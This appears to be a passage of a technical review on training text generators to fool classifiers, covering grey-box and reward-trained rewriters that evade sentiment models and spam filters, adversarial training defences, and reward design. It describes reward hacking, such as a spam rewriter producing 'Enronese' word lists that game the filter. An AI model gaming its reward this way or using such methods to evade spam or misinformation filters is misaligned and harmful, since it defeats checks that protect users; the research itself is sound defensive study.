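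These sentences are not fluent, and a grammar checker would flag several of them. They come from a generator trained with $\phi = 9$. The paper's main comparison with other attacks uses $\phi = 5$, so the rewrites in that comparison may be better. The target still got the first example wrong, classifying the review as positive with 94 percent confidence although it ends "i think it sucks".

### The grey-box framework

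Xu, Zhong and colleagues (2021), in *Grey-box Adversarial Attack And Defence For Sentiment Classification*, call their method grey-box because it needs the target's gradients during training but no access to the target afterwards. They trained an autoencoder on about 407,000 Yelp reviews of up to 50 tokens and connected it to the target with the Gumbel-softmax. They had tried a paraphraser first, but it adapted poorly to Yelp reviews. The generator minimises

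$$L = \lambda_1\big(\lambda_2 L_{s2s} + (1-\lambda_2)L_{sem}\big) + (1-\lambda_1)L_{adv}.$$

$L_{s2s}$ is the error in reproducing the input, and $L_{adv}$ is the log-probability that the target gives to the correct label. The paper defines $L_{sem}$ as the cosine similarity between the average word embeddings of the two texts, but minimising that would make the texts less similar in meaning, so a minus sign is probably missing.

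The basic version learned to attack in only one direction. It left the target with 99.8 percent accuracy on positive reviews and 28.4 percent on negative ones, presumably because adding positive words to everything was easier than learning both directions. Xu and colleagues balanced the attack by training on whichever class had the larger adversarial loss in each batch. They also tried three ways of preserving the label:

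- Label smoothing sets a milder goal for the attack, such as 60 percent confidence in the wrong label instead of 100, so the generator has less reason to reverse the sentiment completely.
- Counter-fitted embeddings push antonyms apart, like those in TextFooler.
- A copy mechanism lets the generator rewrite only the words to which an LSTM classifier pays most attention, and copies the rest.

Two annotators read small samples from versions that left the target with similar accuracy, between 74 and 77 percent:

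| Version | Sentiment kept | Reversed | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced loss only | 12% | 8% | 80% |
| Label smoothing | 46% | 10% | 44% |
| Smoothing and counter-fitted embeddings | 64% | 8% | 28% |
| Both, with copying | 68% | 2% | 30% |

The generator in the first row rarely reversed a text's sentiment, but annotators usually could not tell the sentiment of what it wrote. This differs from Ren and colleagues' account of their own generator.

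Xu and colleagues compared the full version with edit-based attacks, tuning each to cause a similar drop in the accuracy of an LSTM classifier, which started at 96.8 percent. At the strongest setting, TextFooler lowered accuracy to 62.2 percent with a USE similarity of 0.83, and the generator lowered it to 66.5 percent with a similarity of 0.67. TextFooler's text also scored higher for fluency. Crowd workers also judged TextFooler's rewrites the closest to the originals and the most natural, but found the generator's best at keeping the sentiment. The generator took 0.03 seconds per review, compared with 1 second for TextFooler, not counting the generator's training.

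*CAT-Gen* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2020) tries to preserve a review's sentiment label by changing an unrelated attribute, the product category. The generator learns from the gradients of a product-category classifier, and the attack picks the category whose version of the review most misleads the sentiment classifier. In one example, a positive review of an "amazing knife" became a review of an "amazing case", which the sentiment classifier labelled negative. But the rewrite also changed "only switched because" to "only problem because", which adds a complaint. Wang and colleagues found that the Gumbel-softmax could make training unstable and that the output sometimes repeated the input.

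### Training the classifier to resist the generator

Xu and colleagues' framework also trains a defence. It starts with two copies of the target. One stays fixed and supplies the gradients for the attack, while the other learns from both the original reviews and the generator's rewrites, which keep the original labels. Training takes two defending steps for every attacking step. For comparison, Xu and colleagues trained two other classifiers on finished examples from TextFooler and HotFlip. The table gives accuracy under each attack:

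| Attack | Original classifier | Trained on TextFooler | Trained on HotFlip | Trained with the generator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.8% | 96.9% | 96.6% | 97.2% |
| TextFooler | 73.6% | 74.5% | 66.4% | 76.5% |
| HotFlip | 75.3% | 80.1% | 61.2% | 97.1% |
| Xu and colleagues' generator | 74.0% | 86.3% | 83.2% | 90.0% |

Joint training gave the best results in every row, but its gain against TextFooler was only 2.9 points. The near immunity to HotFlip may overstate the classifier's robustness. HotFlip relies on the target's gradients and TextFooler doesn't, so training that made the gradients less informative without making the classifier much more robust would produce the same pattern.

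Ren and colleagues added 4,000 texts that the generator had written from scratch to the Rotten Tomatoes training data and 8,000 to the IMDB data. The classifier's accuracy on new texts from the same generator rose from 0 to more than 90 percent, and its accuracy on real reviews stayed about the same. Human judges had accepted only about three quarters of the generator's texts as valid, so the classifier agreed with the requested labels more often than people did, probably because it had learned to recognise the generator's style.

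Such a defence can be narrow. In *CAT-Gen*, training on the generated examples raised accuracy on new examples of the same kind from 49.3 to 92.5 percent, but accuracy on TextFooler's examples barely changed, from 84.7 to 84.4 percent. Sinha, Balashankar and colleagues (2023), in *Break it, Imitate it, Fix it*, found that training on synthetic attacks made classifiers less robust to human-written ones unless the generator had learned from human attacks. Training with a generator that had learned from them raised accuracy on a later round of human-written inference problems from 32.5 to 43.4 percent. An attack's success rate did not predict how useful its examples were for defence.

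Researchers now also use joint training for detectors of machine-generated text. In *Iron Sharpens Iron* (2025), the attacker uses a substitute model to find the most important words and perturb their embeddings, and the detector then trains on the resulting texts. The attacker in *Fight Poison with Poison* (2026) learns from its earlier rewrites and the detector's labels, without using gradients.

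### Connecting models with different vocabularies

Multiplying the generator's probabilities by the target's embedding table works only if both models number the same words in the same order. Pretrained models seldom do. Roth, Jauregi Unanue and colleagues (2024), in *A Generative Adversarial Attack for Multilingual Text Classifiers*, solve this with a vocabulary-mapping matrix $M_i$ for each model $i$ that reads the generator's output:

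$$W_i = P M_i E_i.$$

Each row of $M_i$ maps one of the generator's roughly 250,000 tokens to the other model's vocabulary. If both vocabularies contain the token, the row has a single 1. Otherwise, the other model's tokeniser splits the token into pieces that share the weight equally. If "charmingly" became "charm", "ing" and "ly", each piece would get one third. This lets gradients pass through but loses some accuracy, because the target receives one averaged vector in training and three tokens in sequence during the attack. *Direction-Aware Token Credit Assignment with Reward-Model Gradients* (2026), which uses gradients from a reward model to train a language model, also has to match two vocabularies, but it leaves out tokens whose positions it can't match reliably.

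Roth and colleagues started from mT5, a multilingual model from Google, and first trained it to paraphrase in Arabic, English, French, German and Spanish, with 100,000 pairs per language. They then trained it to attack a multilingual version of DistilBERT, a smaller relative of BERT. Leaving out the thresholds, the generator maximises

$$o(x,x') = \alpha_v v + \alpha_s s - \alpha_l l - \alpha_{KL} D_{KL}.$$

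Here $v$ is the drop in the target's confidence in the correct label, $s$ is the similarity between the embeddings of the two texts, and $l$ is the drop in confidence that the text is still in its original language. The published formula adds $l$, although the paper's stopping rule subtracts it. $D_{KL}$ measures how far the generator has drifted from the original paraphraser. The thresholds keep training from improving one of these measures by making the others worse. With two labels, for example, any drop in the target's confidence beyond 0.5 no longer counts. A further penalty keeps the rewrites in a batch about as varied as the originals.

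Longer training made the attack stronger and the text worse, so Roth and colleagues stopped when a combined score for both no longer improved. They set the weights and thresholds largely by hand, partly by judging samples. Training also needs a GPU with a lot of memory to hold the other models as well as the generator.

In tests on product reviews and tweets of up to 32 tokens, the generator produced 32 candidates per text, and all of them were tested on the target. A candidate counted as a success if it changed the label and passed checks of similarity, fluency and language. The generator clearly beat multilingual versions of two edit-based attacks, BAE and CLARE, when they were limited to few queries. At least one of the two often overtook it with more queries, but typically needed 512 or more. All three methods did poorly in Arabic.

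A rewrite could pass the tests without keeping the original meaning. One French reviewer described a new battery as "disappointing" and barely better than the old one. The generator changed this to much better than the old one and removed the disappointment, so the target was right to change its label to positive. The rewrite still passed, with a similarity of 0.75 against a minimum of 0.6. Roth and colleagues had set that minimum just below the paraphraser's typical score of 0.65 to avoid restricting the generator too much. Without the similarity term, the changes were worse. For example, "cashews" became "cashiers". When the language term was removed, "Super, hilft schnell" ("Great, helps quickly") became "Solch ein ayuda!", a mix of German and Spanish.

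### When the attacker has no gradients

An attacker who can't get the target's gradients can train the generator on a substitute and hope that its texts also fool the real target. In *MALCOM*, a comment generator trained on gradients from one recurrent network made five unseen detectors label articles as real about 90 percent of the time. However, Le and colleagues assumed that all the detectors had the same training data as the substitute, and copying a real comment from a related article already worked 64 to 82 percent of the time.

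In *A Differentiable Language Model Adversarial Attack on Text Classifiers*, Fursov, Zaytsev and colleagues (2021) used an LSTM trained on half the data as a substitute for RoBERTa, an improved version of BERT. Their attack, DILMA, adjusts a language model separately for each input, starting from the same weights each time. It lowered RoBERTa's accuracy on movie-review phrases from 94 to 57 percent, but sampling from the unadjusted language model alone lowered it to 72 percent. Some of the further drop came from rewrites that changed the meaning, as when "flat, misguided comedy" became "witty and misguide good comedy". Readers gave the original label to only about 70 percent of DILMA's rewrites.

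Xu and colleagues found much weaker transfer. Rewrites that lowered the LSTM's accuracy from 96.8 to 66.5 percent lowered BERT's only from 97.0 to 90.1 percent, which implies success rates of about 31 and 7 percent.

Even when a substitute model replaces the target, every other test in the loss must also supply gradients. A grammar checker that returns only pass or fail can't help train the generator this way, and neither can a human reader's judgment of the label.

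## Training a rewriter by reward

Many targets return only confidence scores, but an attacker can use these as rewards to train a generator. The generator rewrites a text, the target scores the result, and training makes rewrites with high rewards more likely. This method is called policy-gradient training, a form of reinforcement learning. The reward can be any number a program can compute, even if it has no gradient.

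### REINFORCE

The basic algorithm is REINFORCE, which Williams (1992) introduced in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*. Write $p_\theta(x'|x)$ for the probability that a generator with weights $\theta$ rewrites $x$ as $x'$, and $r(x')$ for the reward. Training should raise the average reward,

$$J(\theta) = \sum_{x'} p_\theta(x'|x)\, r(x').$$

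This sum runs over every possible sentence, which is far too many to try. But the derivative of $\log p$ is $\nabla p / p$, so $\nabla p = p\,\nabla \log p$, and therefore

$$\nabla J = \sum_{x'} r(x')\,\nabla p_\theta(x'|x) = \mathbb{E}_{x' \sim p_\theta}\big[r(x')\,\nabla \log p_\theta(x'|x)\big].$$

The last form is an average over the generator's output, so the attacker can estimate it by sampling a few rewrites. It multiplies the reward by the derivative of the generator's log-probability and contains no other derivative, so the attacker doesn't need access to the target's internals. The target also receives real words during training, which avoids the mismatch between soft words and real ones.

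The drawback is that the generator learns much less from each text. A gradient from the target estimates the effect of every word at every position, while a reward is one number for the whole sentence. *Adversarial Learning for Neural Dialogue Generation* (Li, Monroe and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a dialogue system that answers "what's your name" with "I don't know". The low reward counts equally against all three words, although "I" was a good start.

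### Why a baseline helps

Estimates from a few samples are noisy. The usual remedy is to subtract a number $b$, called a baseline, from the reward. If $b$ does not depend on the sampled rewrite, this leaves the average gradient unchanged, because the probabilities always sum to 1:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[b\,\nabla \log p_\theta\big] = b \sum_{x'} \nabla p_\theta(x'|x) = b\,\nabla 1 = 0.$$

But a baseline can greatly reduce the noise. In *The Definitive Guide to Policy Gradients in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Lehmann (2024) shows that, under a simplifying assumption, the variance is lowest when the baseline $b$ equals the average reward.

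Suppose a generator is writing the invented review from the TextFooler example. It has written "a slow but quaint" and is choosing the last word. The reward is the target's confidence in the wrong label, "negative", which is 0.39 for "film", 0.42 for "movie" and 0.56 for "flick". The generator gives these words probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, so the average reward is 0.413.

Suppose that it samples two rewrites, one ending in "film" and one in "flick". The derivative of a sampled word's log-probability is $1-p$ with respect to its own score and $-p$ with respect to the score of any other word, where $p$ is the probability of the word whose score changes. Multiplying by the rewards gives the following changes to the scores, before scaling by the step size:

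| | film | movie | flick |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the "film" sample (reward 0.39) | 0.117 | −0.078 | −0.039 |
| From the "flick" sample (reward 0.56) | −0.392 | −0.112 | 0.504 |
| Average, no baseline | −0.138 | −0.095 | 0.233 |
| Average, with baseline | −0.085 | 0.000 | 0.085 |

Without a baseline, each sample raises the score of its own word because both rewards are positive. The score of "movie" falls only because neither sample contained it, even though its reward is higher than that of "film". In the last row, each sample's baseline is the other sample's reward, so the multipliers are −0.17 for "film" and +0.17 for "flick". The update moves probability from the worse sample to the better one and leaves the score of "movie" unchanged.

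Both samples will be "film" 49 percent of the time. Without a baseline, the update then makes "film" more likely, although it is the worst of the three words. The baseline prevents this because the two rewards cancel, so the update changes nothing.

When the generator draws one sample, the estimated change to the score of "flick" averages 0.0147 with or without a baseline, but using the average reward as the baseline reduces the standard deviation from 0.163 to 0.039. Without the baseline, the generator would need about 17 times as many samples to get an equally precise estimate, and each sample requires a query.

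In practice the average reward is unknown, so researchers approximate it. *Back to Basics* (Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues, 2024) describes using either a running average of past rewards or the mean reward of the other samples for the same input. Group-relative optimisation, a more recent method, also compares samples for the same input. *Self-critical Sequence Training for Image Captioning* (Rennie, Marcheret and colleagues, 2016) instead uses the reward of the model's greedy output, which takes the most probable word at each step. Training then makes a sample more likely if it scores higher than the greedy output and less likely if it scores lower.

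Luo (2020) compared these choices on image captions in *A Better Variant of Self-Critical Sequence Training*. With five samples per image, using the mean reward of the other four as the baseline gave less noisy gradients and better captions than the greedy baseline. Using only one other sample, as in the table above, gave slightly worse captions than the greedy baseline.

A baseline that is too low also makes nearly every sample count as a success, so the model commits to whatever it tried first. *Beyond variance reduction* (Chung, Thomas and colleagues, 2020) tested this with two choices, which earned rewards of 1 and 0, and a baseline of −1. Between 5 and 22 percent of runs settled on the worse choice, depending on the step size. The test used a variant called natural policy gradient. For this variant, *The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (2023) finds that a baseline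 helps mainly by making updates less aggressive, not by reducing their variance.

### DANCin SEQ2SEQ: the target as discriminator

In *DANCin SEQ2SEQ*, Wong (2017) used REINFORCE to train a generator to rewrite spam so that a filter would accept it. Wong adapted the method from Li and colleagues' GAN-like dialogue system, in which a discriminator learns to tell human replies from generated ones and its score is the generator's reward. Wong calls the training "GAN-style" but replaced the discriminator with a fixed spam filter, so only the generator learns.

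A reward for fooling the filter would not preserve the meaning, so Wong added a second model, the "impartial judge". This is an autoencoder trained on emails. Wong expected it to judge similarity more fairly than the filter because it had not learned to separate spam from other mail. The reward is

$$r(x') = \lambda\, Q(x') + (1-\lambda)\cos\big(E(x), E(x')\big),$$

where $Q$ is the filter's confidence that the rewrite is not spam and $E$ is the judge's encoder. Wong tried values of 0.5, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.95 for $\lambda$.

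The emails came from the Enron Spam dataset, which contains about 17,000 spam messages and 16,500 legitimate ones. To limit the computation needed for training, Wong cut or padded each email to 30 tokens and replaced all but 4,628 distinct tokens with a marker for unknown words. The filter was a Naive Bayes classifier, which adds up the evidence from each word and ignores word order. It reached 96.0 percent accuracy on validation data. The generator trained on 1,717 spam messages that had not been used to build the filter or the judge. It started with the judge's weights, so at first it copied its input. The baseline was a running average of past rewards.

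Word edits should work well against such a filter. The filter adds up the evidence from each word, so the effect of one swap does not depend on the others, and a greedy search finds the best set of swaps for any given list of synonyms. Wong did not compare the generator with a word-edit attack.

In the examples from training on all 1,717 messages, the generator often raised the filter's confidence that an email was legitimate, but never from below 0.5 to above it:

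| $\lambda$ | Original | Rewrite | Confidence before | Confidence after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | "more fresh version of program" | "your version of programs" | 0.00008 | 0.002 |
| 0.5 | "you have won a prize" | "you have won a" | 0.000000003 | 0.0000002 |
| 0.8 | "party like a pro" | "a quality performance" | 0.00005 | 0.0005 |
| 0.95 | "why pay more?" | "why pay us?" | $4 \times 10^{-17}$ | $5 \times 10^{-16}$ |

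Wong saw two useful strategies in such examples. The generator replaced words typical of spam with milder ones, and it deleted other words or replaced them with punctuation or the marker for unknown words. But some rewrites made little sense. An advertisement that promised to make readers "look younger" and "lose weight" became "my age l i ve a long times weight weeks in in best".

The generator is very unlikely to have learned these particular changes from the reward. At $\lambda = 0.5$, raising the confidence from 0.00008 to 0.002 adds only about 0.001 to the reward, and a 0.002 drop in cosine similarity would cancel that. In the last row of the table, the gain is far less than a trillionth. The changes may have carried over from emails closer to the threshold, or they may be copying errors. A reward based on the logarithm of the confidence would have reflected this progress.

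### Three failures

Wong describes three training failures. In the first, the rewritten text drifted from the original meaning, especially at high values of $\lambda$. For example, an email that began "winning notifications!!! easy way lottery agency number" became "winning winning!!! our teens health health promotions".

The second was reward hacking, in which a model raises its measured reward without doing what the reward was meant to measure. As training went on, the generator began to write strings of words common in legitimate Enron mail, such as "consulting hourahead calculation terminated agenda ebiz", which Wong calls "Enronese". Naive Bayes ignores word order, so the filter confidently accepted these lists.

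The reward formula makes Enronese a good solution. An exact copy of an obvious spam message earns about $1-\lambda$, since its similarity is 1 and the filter's confidence is close to 0. A list of words that fools the filter completely earns $\lambda$ plus a term for similarity. At $\lambda = 0.95$, the copy earns 0.05 and the list earns at least 0.90, even at the lowest possible similarity. At $\lambda = 0.5$, the list still beats the copy if its similarity is above zero. A good adversarial example would earn more than either, but the generator would first have to find one.

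The third failure was mode collapse. In every experiment, output quality fell sharply, and within one to four epochs (passes through the training emails) the generator produced only repetitive, nearly meaningless tokens. At ten emails per batch, that is about 170 to 690 updates. Wong searched over learning rates and other settings, but none prevented the collapse. Wong therefore could not test the attack on a whole dataset, and the paper gives no success rate.

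Wong suggests that sparse rewards caused the collapse, as Li and colleagues had argued for their dialogue system, whose perplexity rose sharply after a few hours of training even though they had pretrained the generator. Low rewards indicate that the current outputs are bad, but not what a good output would be, and random sampling is very unlikely to find one. Li and colleagues stabilized training by also training the generator on real human replies. An attacker can't do the same because nobody has written correct adversarial rewrites to train on.

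Two other features of Wong's setup may have contributed to the collapse. A string that fools the filter earns a high reward whatever the original email was, so the adversarial part of the reward does not discourage repetition. Wong also used one baseline for all emails. Almost any rewrite of an email that the filter nearly accepts can earn an above-average reward, so training would reinforce whatever the generator wrote, as in the experiments by Chung and colleagues. Wong does not report the rewards of the collapsed outputs, which would help distinguish these explanations.

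### Starting with easy emails

Wong then tried to make rewards less sparse by training only on the tenth of the emails (171) that the filter was least sure were spam. In one example, the rewriter changed "just found a site" to "have found a site", and the filter's confidence that the email was legitimate rose from 0.08 to 0.13. The paraphrase is reasonable, but the filter still classified the email as spam.

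Another rewrite did fool the filter. The original was a letter from a man who called himself the "son of the late former president" of a country. The rewrite contained "i contacted a director" and ended with "president - president president ceo". The filter's confidence rose from 0.008 to 0.984, but the rewrite lost the letter's meaning.

The subset would also contain messages that the filter had already let through. If the filter's error rate on spam matched its overall rate of 4 percent, about 69 of the 171 emails needed no rewriting. One of Wong's earlier examples, "smart spam control", already had a confidence of 0.99. Training on the easy emails still ended in mode collapse after several epochs. Wong proposed starting with easy emails and gradually adding harder ones, but did not test this.

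### A rewriter for words and characters

Vijayaraghavan and Roy avoided this collapse in *Generating Black-Box Adversarial Examples for Text Classifiers Using a Deep Reinforced Model* (2019). Their generator, AEG (Adversarial Examples Generator), can both paraphrase and misspell. Its encoder reads the text as both words and characters. Its decoder chooses each word at one level and spells it out at another, with or without an error.

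The generator also contains a rough substitute for the target, a small part of the encoder that learns to predict the target's output from a weighted summary of the words. The largest weights go to the words that seem to matter most to the target. At each step, the decoder uses this summary to build a "perturbation vector", which indicates whether to change the next word. AEG learns to rank words during training, whereas TextFooler needs new queries to rank the words in each text.

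Vijayaraghavan and Roy first trained AEG on 5 million paraphrase pairs from translated text, Quora questions and tweets. They added random misspellings to at most 10 percent of the words in each text, and also included pairs that differed only in spelling. A training pair might match "movie was good" with "film is gud". This stage did not use the target, so AEG learned to write plausible variations but not which of them would fool a classifier.

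The second stage used self-critical training with three rewards:

$$r(y) = R_A + 0.5\,R_S + 0.25\,R_L.$$

$R_A$ is 1 minus the target's confidence in the correct label. $R_S$ is the similarity in meaning between the rewrite and the original, estimated by another network. $R_L$ is their similarity in spelling, estimated by a further network trained to approximate the Levenshtein distance, which is the number of single-character edits needed to turn one text into the other.

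### The printed loss

The formula that Vijayaraghavan and Roy give for this stage differs from standard self-critical training. If $y'$ is the sampled rewrite and $\hat y$ the greedy one, the two losses are

$$J_{\text{standard}} = -\big(r(y') - r(\hat y)\big)\log p(y'), \qquad J_{\text{printed}} = -\big(r(y') - r(\hat y)\big)\log p(\hat y).$$

The standard update, from Rennie and colleagues, changes the probability of the sampled rewrite, but the printed version changes that of the greedy rewrite, and in the wrong direction. In the earlier example, the greedy word is "film", with a reward of 0.39. Suppose the sampled word is "flick", with a reward of 0.56. The standard update would raise the score of "flick" by 0.153 and lower that of "film" by 0.119. The printed version would raise the score of "film" by 0.051 and lower that of "flick" by 0.017, so a better sample would make the worse word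 more likely.

The formula is probably a misprint, because the paper's prose describes the standard method and the attack became much stronger with this training. But anyone who reimplements AEG from the printed formula will train it to lower its reward.

### Results on movie reviews and news

Vijayaraghavan and Roy attacked two convolutional classifiers. One reads IMDB reviews as words and had an accuracy of 89.95 percent. The other reads AG News articles as characters and had an accuracy of 89.11 percent. They trained AEG on texts that the targets had not seen in training. They report the relative fall in accuracy, which is equivalent to the attack success rate if no rewrite corrects an earlier mistake:

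| Attack | IMDB, relative fall | IMDB, accuracy left | AG News, relative fall | AG News, accuracy left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random edit to one word | 2.5% | 87.7% | 9.6% | 80.5% |
| Back-translation | 25.4% | 67.1% | 22.5% | 69.1% |
| AEG without reinforcement learning | 38.1% | 55.7% | 33.6% | 59.2% |
| DeepWordBug | 68.7% | 28.1% | 65.8% | 30.5% |
| AEG | 79.4% | 18.5% | 72.2% | 24.8% |

Reinforcement learning roughly doubled AEG's success on both datasets. This moved AEG from well below DeepWordBug, an edit-based attack that finds and misspells the most important words, to 6 to 11 points above it. The paper does not report how many queries either attack used or how many words DeepWordBug could change, so this is weak evidence that AEG is the better attack. The comparison also leaves out attacks that swap in synonyms, such as the genetic search by Alzantot and colleagues.

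The reward mattered more than the design of the network. With Vijayaraghavan and Roy's full model, accuracy fell by 79.4 percent on IMDB and 72.2 percent on AG News. When they replaced the two-level decoder with one that wrote only characters, the falls were 73.5 and 68.6 percent. Without the perturbation vector, they were 71.5 and 65.9 percent. These changes reduced the fall by at most 8 points, while removing reinforcement learning reduced it by 41 points on IMDB and 39 on AG News.

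In the human evaluation, three workers judged each of 100 successful rewrites. They gave the rewrite the original's correct label in 94.6 percent of judgements. The figure for StyleAdv's movie reviews was only 49.5 percent, but the studies are hard to compare. Vijayaraghavan and Roy showed workers the original next to the rewrite, which could have influenced their answers. IMDB reviews are also long, so the sentiment is often still clear after several changes. The average similarity rating was 1.916 on a scale from 0 ("very different") to 3 ("very similar"). Vijayaraghavan and Roy conclude that the rewrites preserve meaning, but the rating suggests that workers noticed substantial changes.

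### What pretraining changed

AEG's reward was not much stricter than Wong's. If each of its three parts runs from 0 to 1, fooling the target accounts for 1 of the possible 1.75 points, or 57 percent. Wong's lowest setting for that share was 50 percent, and it also ended in collapse. An unrelated text that fools the target would earn AEG 1 point, while an exact copy that the target classifies correctly with full confidence would earn 0.75. AEG could therefore have developed its own version of Enronese under this reward.

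Wong's generator was pretrained to copy its input, while AEG was pretrained to rewrite it. A good copier gives nearly all its probability to the original words, so most of its samples are copies and get almost the same reward. The rest are mostly copying errors. Before any reinforcement learning, AEG already produced paraphrases and misspellings, and more than a third of its rewrites fooled the IMDB classifier. Because successful rewrites were already among its samples, training could make them more common.

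Research on translation supports this explanation. *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks* (2015) recommends starting from a model trained on real sentences, because a random one would have to search an enormous number of possible outputs. Its method first applies REINFORCE to only the last two or three words of each sentence, then gradually extends it to the whole sentence. *Revisiting the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation* (Kiegeland and Kreutzer, 2021) notes that a randomly initialised translator would never learn, since none of its samples would earn any reward.

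Pretraining also limits what a model can learn from a reward. In *On the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*, Choshen, Fox and colleagues (2019) simulated choosing a single word from a vocabulary of about 30,000. REINFORCE made the best word the most probable within 100,000 steps only if that word had started as the second most probable. If the word started below fourth place, its probability hardly rose even after a million steps. REINFORCE mostly sampled words that were already likely and made them even more likely.

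Choshen and colleagues suspected that improvements in translation came from this sharpening and not from the reward. Kiegeland and Kreutzer found that the reward did matter when they adapted a translator to a new kind of text. An informative reward raised its score on BLEU, a standard measure of translation quality, by up to 4.5 points, while a constant reward brought no notable improvement. Subtracting the average reward as a baseline accounted for almost 2 of those points, partly because it let training move away from bad samples as well as towards good ones.

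A strong starting model can also make noise less of a problem, because it concentrates its probability on a few sensible words at each step. Ahmadian and colleagues argue that REINFORCE's reputation for failing on text comes mainly from experiments with weakly trained models. In their tests on large language models, plain REINFORCE did better than proximal policy optimisation, a more complicated method that limits the size of each update.

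None of this proves that AEG succeeded because of pretraining. Vijayaraghavan and Roy did not test reinforcement learning without it, and their setup also differed from Wong's in using a baseline specific to each text and in targeting neural networks, which may have given less extreme confidence scores than Naive Bayes. When Vijayaraghavan and Roy made fooling the target almost the only goal, the text began to drift from the original, but slowly and not completely, which they attribute to the pretraining on paraphrases.

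Few researchers followed either example in the next few years. Roth and colleagues suggest that the difficulty of training discouraged them, and cite Wong's failures. The generator that Roth and colleagues built also starts as a paraphraser, but its reward includes a penalty for drifting from the original model.

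## Rewards that hold a paraphraser to the meaning

Roth and colleagues started with Parrot, a public paraphraser built on Google's T5 language model, so their generator could already reword sentences before they trained it against the target. They kept Wong's algorithm, REINFORCE, but changed the reward. They penalized the generator for drifting from the original paraphraser and gave a rewrite no reward unless it passed five tests.

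In each epoch, the generator samples one rewrite of every training sentence, and the target scores it. After the epoch, the generator writes 48 candidates for each sentence, and their average reward becomes that sentence's baseline, $b(x)$. Wong had used one baseline for all emails. With a separate baseline for each sentence, a rewrite counts as good only if it beats the generator's usual result on that sentence.

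### The penalty for drift

Write $\pi$ for the generator in training and $\pi_0$ for a frozen copy of the paraphraser. For one sampled rewrite $x'$ of $T$ tokens, the estimated drift is

$$\hat{D}_{KL} = \frac{1}{T}\big[\log \pi(x'|x) - \log \pi_0(x'|x)\big].$$

Averaged over many rewrites, this estimates the KL divergence between the two models, scaled by length. It is zero when both models assign the rewrite the same probability, and it grows as the generator produces more sentences that would be unlikely under the paraphraser. Wong's "Enronese" would score badly on this measure, because a paraphraser would not turn a lottery scam into a list of accounting terms.

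However, the penalty is small compared with the reward. If the generator gives each token of a rewrite a probability of 0.6 and the frozen paraphraser gives it 0.1, the drift is $\log 6$, or about 1.8. Roth and colleagues multiply the drift by 0.4, so the penalty is about 0.7, while the largest possible reward is 10. To cancel that reward, the generator would have to make every token about 70 billion times as likely as the paraphraser did. The penalty therefore can't stop the generator from using a trick that gets a high reward, and can only favour the more natural of two rewrites with similar rewards.

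Developers of chat models use the same penalty when they train on human preferences. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that without the penalty, the model may exploit errors in the reward. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) notes that some developers now leave it out.

### Five tests and one reward

Three of the tests are the ones described at the start: a contradiction probability below 0.2, a similarity of at least 0.8 and an acceptability of at least 0.5. The other two require the rewrite to be within 30 characters of the original's length, and forbid it to start or end with a contrast phrase such as "however" unless the original does. The reward is

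$$r(x,x') = \max\big(0,\ \min(10,\ 35\,\delta\,V)\big), \qquad V = F_y(x) - F_y(x').$$

$V$ is the drop in the target's confidence in the correct label, and $\delta$ is 1 if the rewrite passes all five tests and 0 otherwise. Training then replaces the plain reward with $r - b(x) - 0.4\,\hat{D}_{KL}$.

The example is again the review "a slow but charming film", which the target labels positive with confidence 0.90. The last column gives a reward like Wong's at $\lambda = 0.5$, an equally weighted sum of similarity and the target's confidence in the wrong label. The review and all the scores are invented.

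| Rewrite | Confidence in "positive" | Similarity | Contradiction | Gated reward | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "a slow but charming film" (a copy) | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.01 | 0 | 0.55 |
| "the film is slow yet charming" | 0.72 | 0.92 | 0.03 | 6.3 | 0.60 |
| "a slow film without any charm" | 0.05 | 0.85 | 0.93 | 0 | 0.90 |

The second rewrite passes every test and lowers the target's confidence by 0.18, so its reward is 35 × 0.18 = 6.3. The third lowers it by 0.85 but contradicts the original, so its reward is 0. If the baseline is 4 and the drift is 1, their training signals are 6.3 − 4 − 0.4 = 1.9 and 0 − 4 − 0.4 = −4.4. Training therefore makes the paraphrase more likely and the contradiction less likely. The weighted sum would do the opposite, because the contradiction gets the highest total.

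The paraphrase earned a reward of 6.3 without changing the label, so the generator can learn from it before its first success. But the reward reaches its maximum once confidence has fallen by 10/35, or about 0.29. For a review that the target labels positive with confidence 0.99, a rewrite that lowers the confidence to 0.70 earns as much as one that changes the label.

### Gates and weighted sums

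If the reward is a weighted sum, a generator can make up for lost meaning by fooling the target more thoroughly. Multiplying the parts of the reward prevents this. Li, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, argue this for language models that learn to write shorter answers. If the reward is $R + \lambda S$, where $R$ measures the quality of the answer and $S$ its brevity, a shorter answer always earns more, even if it is wrong. If the reward is $R \cdot S$, brevity adds nothing when $R$ is zero. Models trained with the sum quickly cut their answers short and did worse on the task at every $\lambda$ tested. Training with the product avoided this.

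Roth and colleagues did not train a version with a weighted sum, so the evidence for their gate comes from other tasks:

- Verma (2026), in *What Broke & Why*, trained a model to answer questions with a search tool, using a weighted sum of five scores. The reward rose while accuracy fell from 26.8 to 19.9 percent. Verma then made the other four scores count only when the answer was at least partly correct, and the hacking stopped.
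- *Agent Learning from Single-Feedback Deployment Experience* (2026) gives zero reward to an agent that produces a malformed file. Without this rule, the training reward collapsed after 40 steps.
- Tu, Li and Wen (2026), in *H²R*, compared the two designs directly on mathematics problems. Accuracy was 45.65 percent when wrong answers earned nothing and 39.13 percent with a weighted sum. These percentages match 21 and 18 correct answers out of 46 test problems, so the difference is small.

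A gate gives the generator no reason to preserve more meaning than the threshold requires, because a rewrite with a similarity of 0.79 earns nothing, while one with 0.80 earns as much as one with 0.99. Verma also warns that the model learns nothing if nearly every rewrite fails the gate. A pretrained paraphraser helps avoid this problem because many of its rewrites pass the tests from the start.

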